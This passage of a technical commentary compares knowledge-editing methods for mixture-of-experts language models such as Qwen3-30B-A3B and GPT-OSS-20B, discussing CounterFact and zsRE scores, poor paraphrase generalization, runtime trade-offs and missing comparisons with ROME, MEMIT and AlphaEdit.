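The rerun's efficacy on CounterFact was within 1.4 points of the original, but its CounterFact generalization and its zsRE efficacy and generalization were 5 to 13 points lower. Maksimov and colleagues used a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in GPT-OSS-20B they edited layers 3 to 5, while the original run edited only layer 5. Either difference could have affected the scores. The scores for the unedited models and the gradient methods are identical to two decimal places in both papers, so Maksimov and colleagues presumably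 copied them from the earlier one.

Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. On zsRE, it lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's efficacy from 41.3% to 6.4%, so the training must have damaged the model badly. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned another mixture-of-experts model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, at half the learning rate and in an earlier layer. After twice as many zsRE edits, that model had 76.7% efficacy and slightly higher specificity than before editing.

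The lower scores on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may partly reflect how the rerun was set up. The solver improves one expert at a time in repeated rounds. Maksimov and colleagues used four rounds for Qwen3-30B-A3B but two for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because it has twice as many experts. In *MoEEdit*'s tests, efficacy and generalization rose quickly over the first few rounds, and six to ten rounds gave the best balance between quality and time, so both models were edited with fewer rounds than that. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which neither method's formulas cover.

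Cai and colleagues independently tested the method from *MoEEdit* on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in vectors that it looks up for short sequences of tokens. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, all in layer 7. Efficacy was 99.1%, but generalization was only 67.1%, and specificity fell 23 points, from 86.8% to 63.5%. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost at most 3.5 points of specificity after half as many edits. The number of edits, the use of a single layer and the difference in model could each have contributed to the larger loss.

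The edited facts were also hard to use in reasoning. Cai and colleagues asked questions that combine two, three or four facts, some of them edited. After edits with this method, telling the model to reason step by step made its answers less accurate, regardless of the number of facts. The same instruction helped after edits with their own method, EngramEdit, which changes the looked-up vectors and leaves the experts unchanged. EngramEdit also scored 97.0% on generalization and 85.2% on specificity on CounterFact. In models of this kind, the looked-up vectors may therefore be a better place for new facts than the experts, although the comparison covers only one model.

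### Why do edits to GPT-OSS-20B generalize so poorly?

Edits with the two expert methods worked on their own prompts in about 95% of cases, but GPT-OSS-20B preferred the new answer on only 38% to 44% of CounterFact paraphrases. Choosing between the old and new answers at random would give 50%.

The expert design may be one reason. GPT-OSS-20B runs four experts per token and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight. If the edit is shared evenly among them, a paraphrase that replaces one expert removes a quarter of the edit in GPT-OSS-20B but only an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The remaining three quarters should often still make the new answer more likely than the old one. For generalization to fall this far, paraphrases would have to replace several experts, or the one that supplies most of the edit. Nobody has reported how much routing at the subject differs between a prompt and its paraphrases, so this explanation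 is a guess.

The zsRE results suggest that the problem comes from the text before the subject. With the same experts and the same edited layer, generalization on GPT-OSS-20B was 68.4% on zsRE, only 13 points below efficacy. A zsRE paraphrase just rewords the question, for example from "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" to "What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?" CounterFact paraphrases often put unrelated text before the subject, which can change both the experts that the router picks for the subject and the keys inside them. The pattern is similar on LongCat-Flash-Lite, where the gap between efficacy and generalization is 32 points on CounterFact and 6 on zsRE. The two datasets use different scoring rules, so their gaps are only roughly comparable.

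Fine-tuning scores higher, at 58.4%, but that is only 8 points above guessing, and its specificity is 55.7%. A model that gives the new answer too readily will do well on paraphrases and badly on neighbouring facts.

The layer may matter as well. In *MoEEdit*'s settings, fine-tuning changed layer 0 of GPT-OSS-20B, while the expert method edited layer 5. At layer 0, only one round of attention has added context to the subject. In Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's example, GPT-OSS-20B also routed the word "apple" to more consistent experts in its first layer than in later ones. A fair test would also apply the expert method to layers 0 to 4, and average the weighted keys over several openings as ROME does.

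### What the faster method gives up

Maksimov and colleagues timed 1,000 CounterFact edits on one H200 graphics card:

| Model | *MoEEdit*, rerun | The same, copied across layers | MoTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 477 s | 105 s | 77 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 469 s | 124 s | 89 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 717 s | 208 s | 113 s |

MoTE takes about a sixth of the time on the Qwen models and a fifth on GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the saving comes from solving only the last edited layer and copying the result to the earlier ones. That shortcut alone makes the expert-by-expert solver 3.4 to 4.6 times faster.

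These times exclude the search for each fact's value, which both methods need. If the search took one second per fact, 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B would take 1,477 seconds with the slower method and 1,077 with the faster one, a saving of 27%. The faster method scores 4 points lower in generalization on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 points lower on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so whether the saving is worth it depends on how often someone edits the model.

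MoTE also depends on rescaling the experts' weights by the key covariance. Without this step, efficacy fell from 97.0% to 63.5% on Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 94.6% to 41.7% on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, efficacy fell by only 7 points and generalization rose by 5, but specificity fell by 11.

Copying an edit across layers can also disturb routing. Changing layers 3 to 6 alters the input to layer 7's router, which may then send a subject to different experts from the ones MoTE computed the edit for. The *MoEEdit* method avoids this by recording the activations again for each layer.

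### The missing comparison with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The main tables in both papers leave out ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Cai and colleagues omit AlphaEdit because its rule applies to one dense matrix, so someone would first have to decide which experts to edit and how to divide the update among them. That is a fair reason not to run the original code, but without a comparison we don't know how much treating experts specially improves on the simplest extension of the dense methods.

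The nearest thing to such a test is the first attempt by Maksimov and colleagues, which they call "Global". It uses the exact least-squares formula without the Tucker restriction. These are its CounterFact scores after 1,000 edits:

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 |

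On Qwen3-30B-A3B, generalization is 17 points lower than in the rerun of *MoEEdit*. Copying the last layer's solution to the earlier layers could explain the whole gap, because the same shortcut lowered the expert-by-expert solver's generalization by almost the same amount, from 86.5% to 69.8%. An exact solution computed separately for each layer might therefore match or beat *MoEEdit*.

A single-edit test would take even less compute, because it needs only the rank-one formula. We could run it on 1,000 CounterFact facts, restoring the original weights after each edit, and compare the scores with ROME's on GPT-J and Llama.
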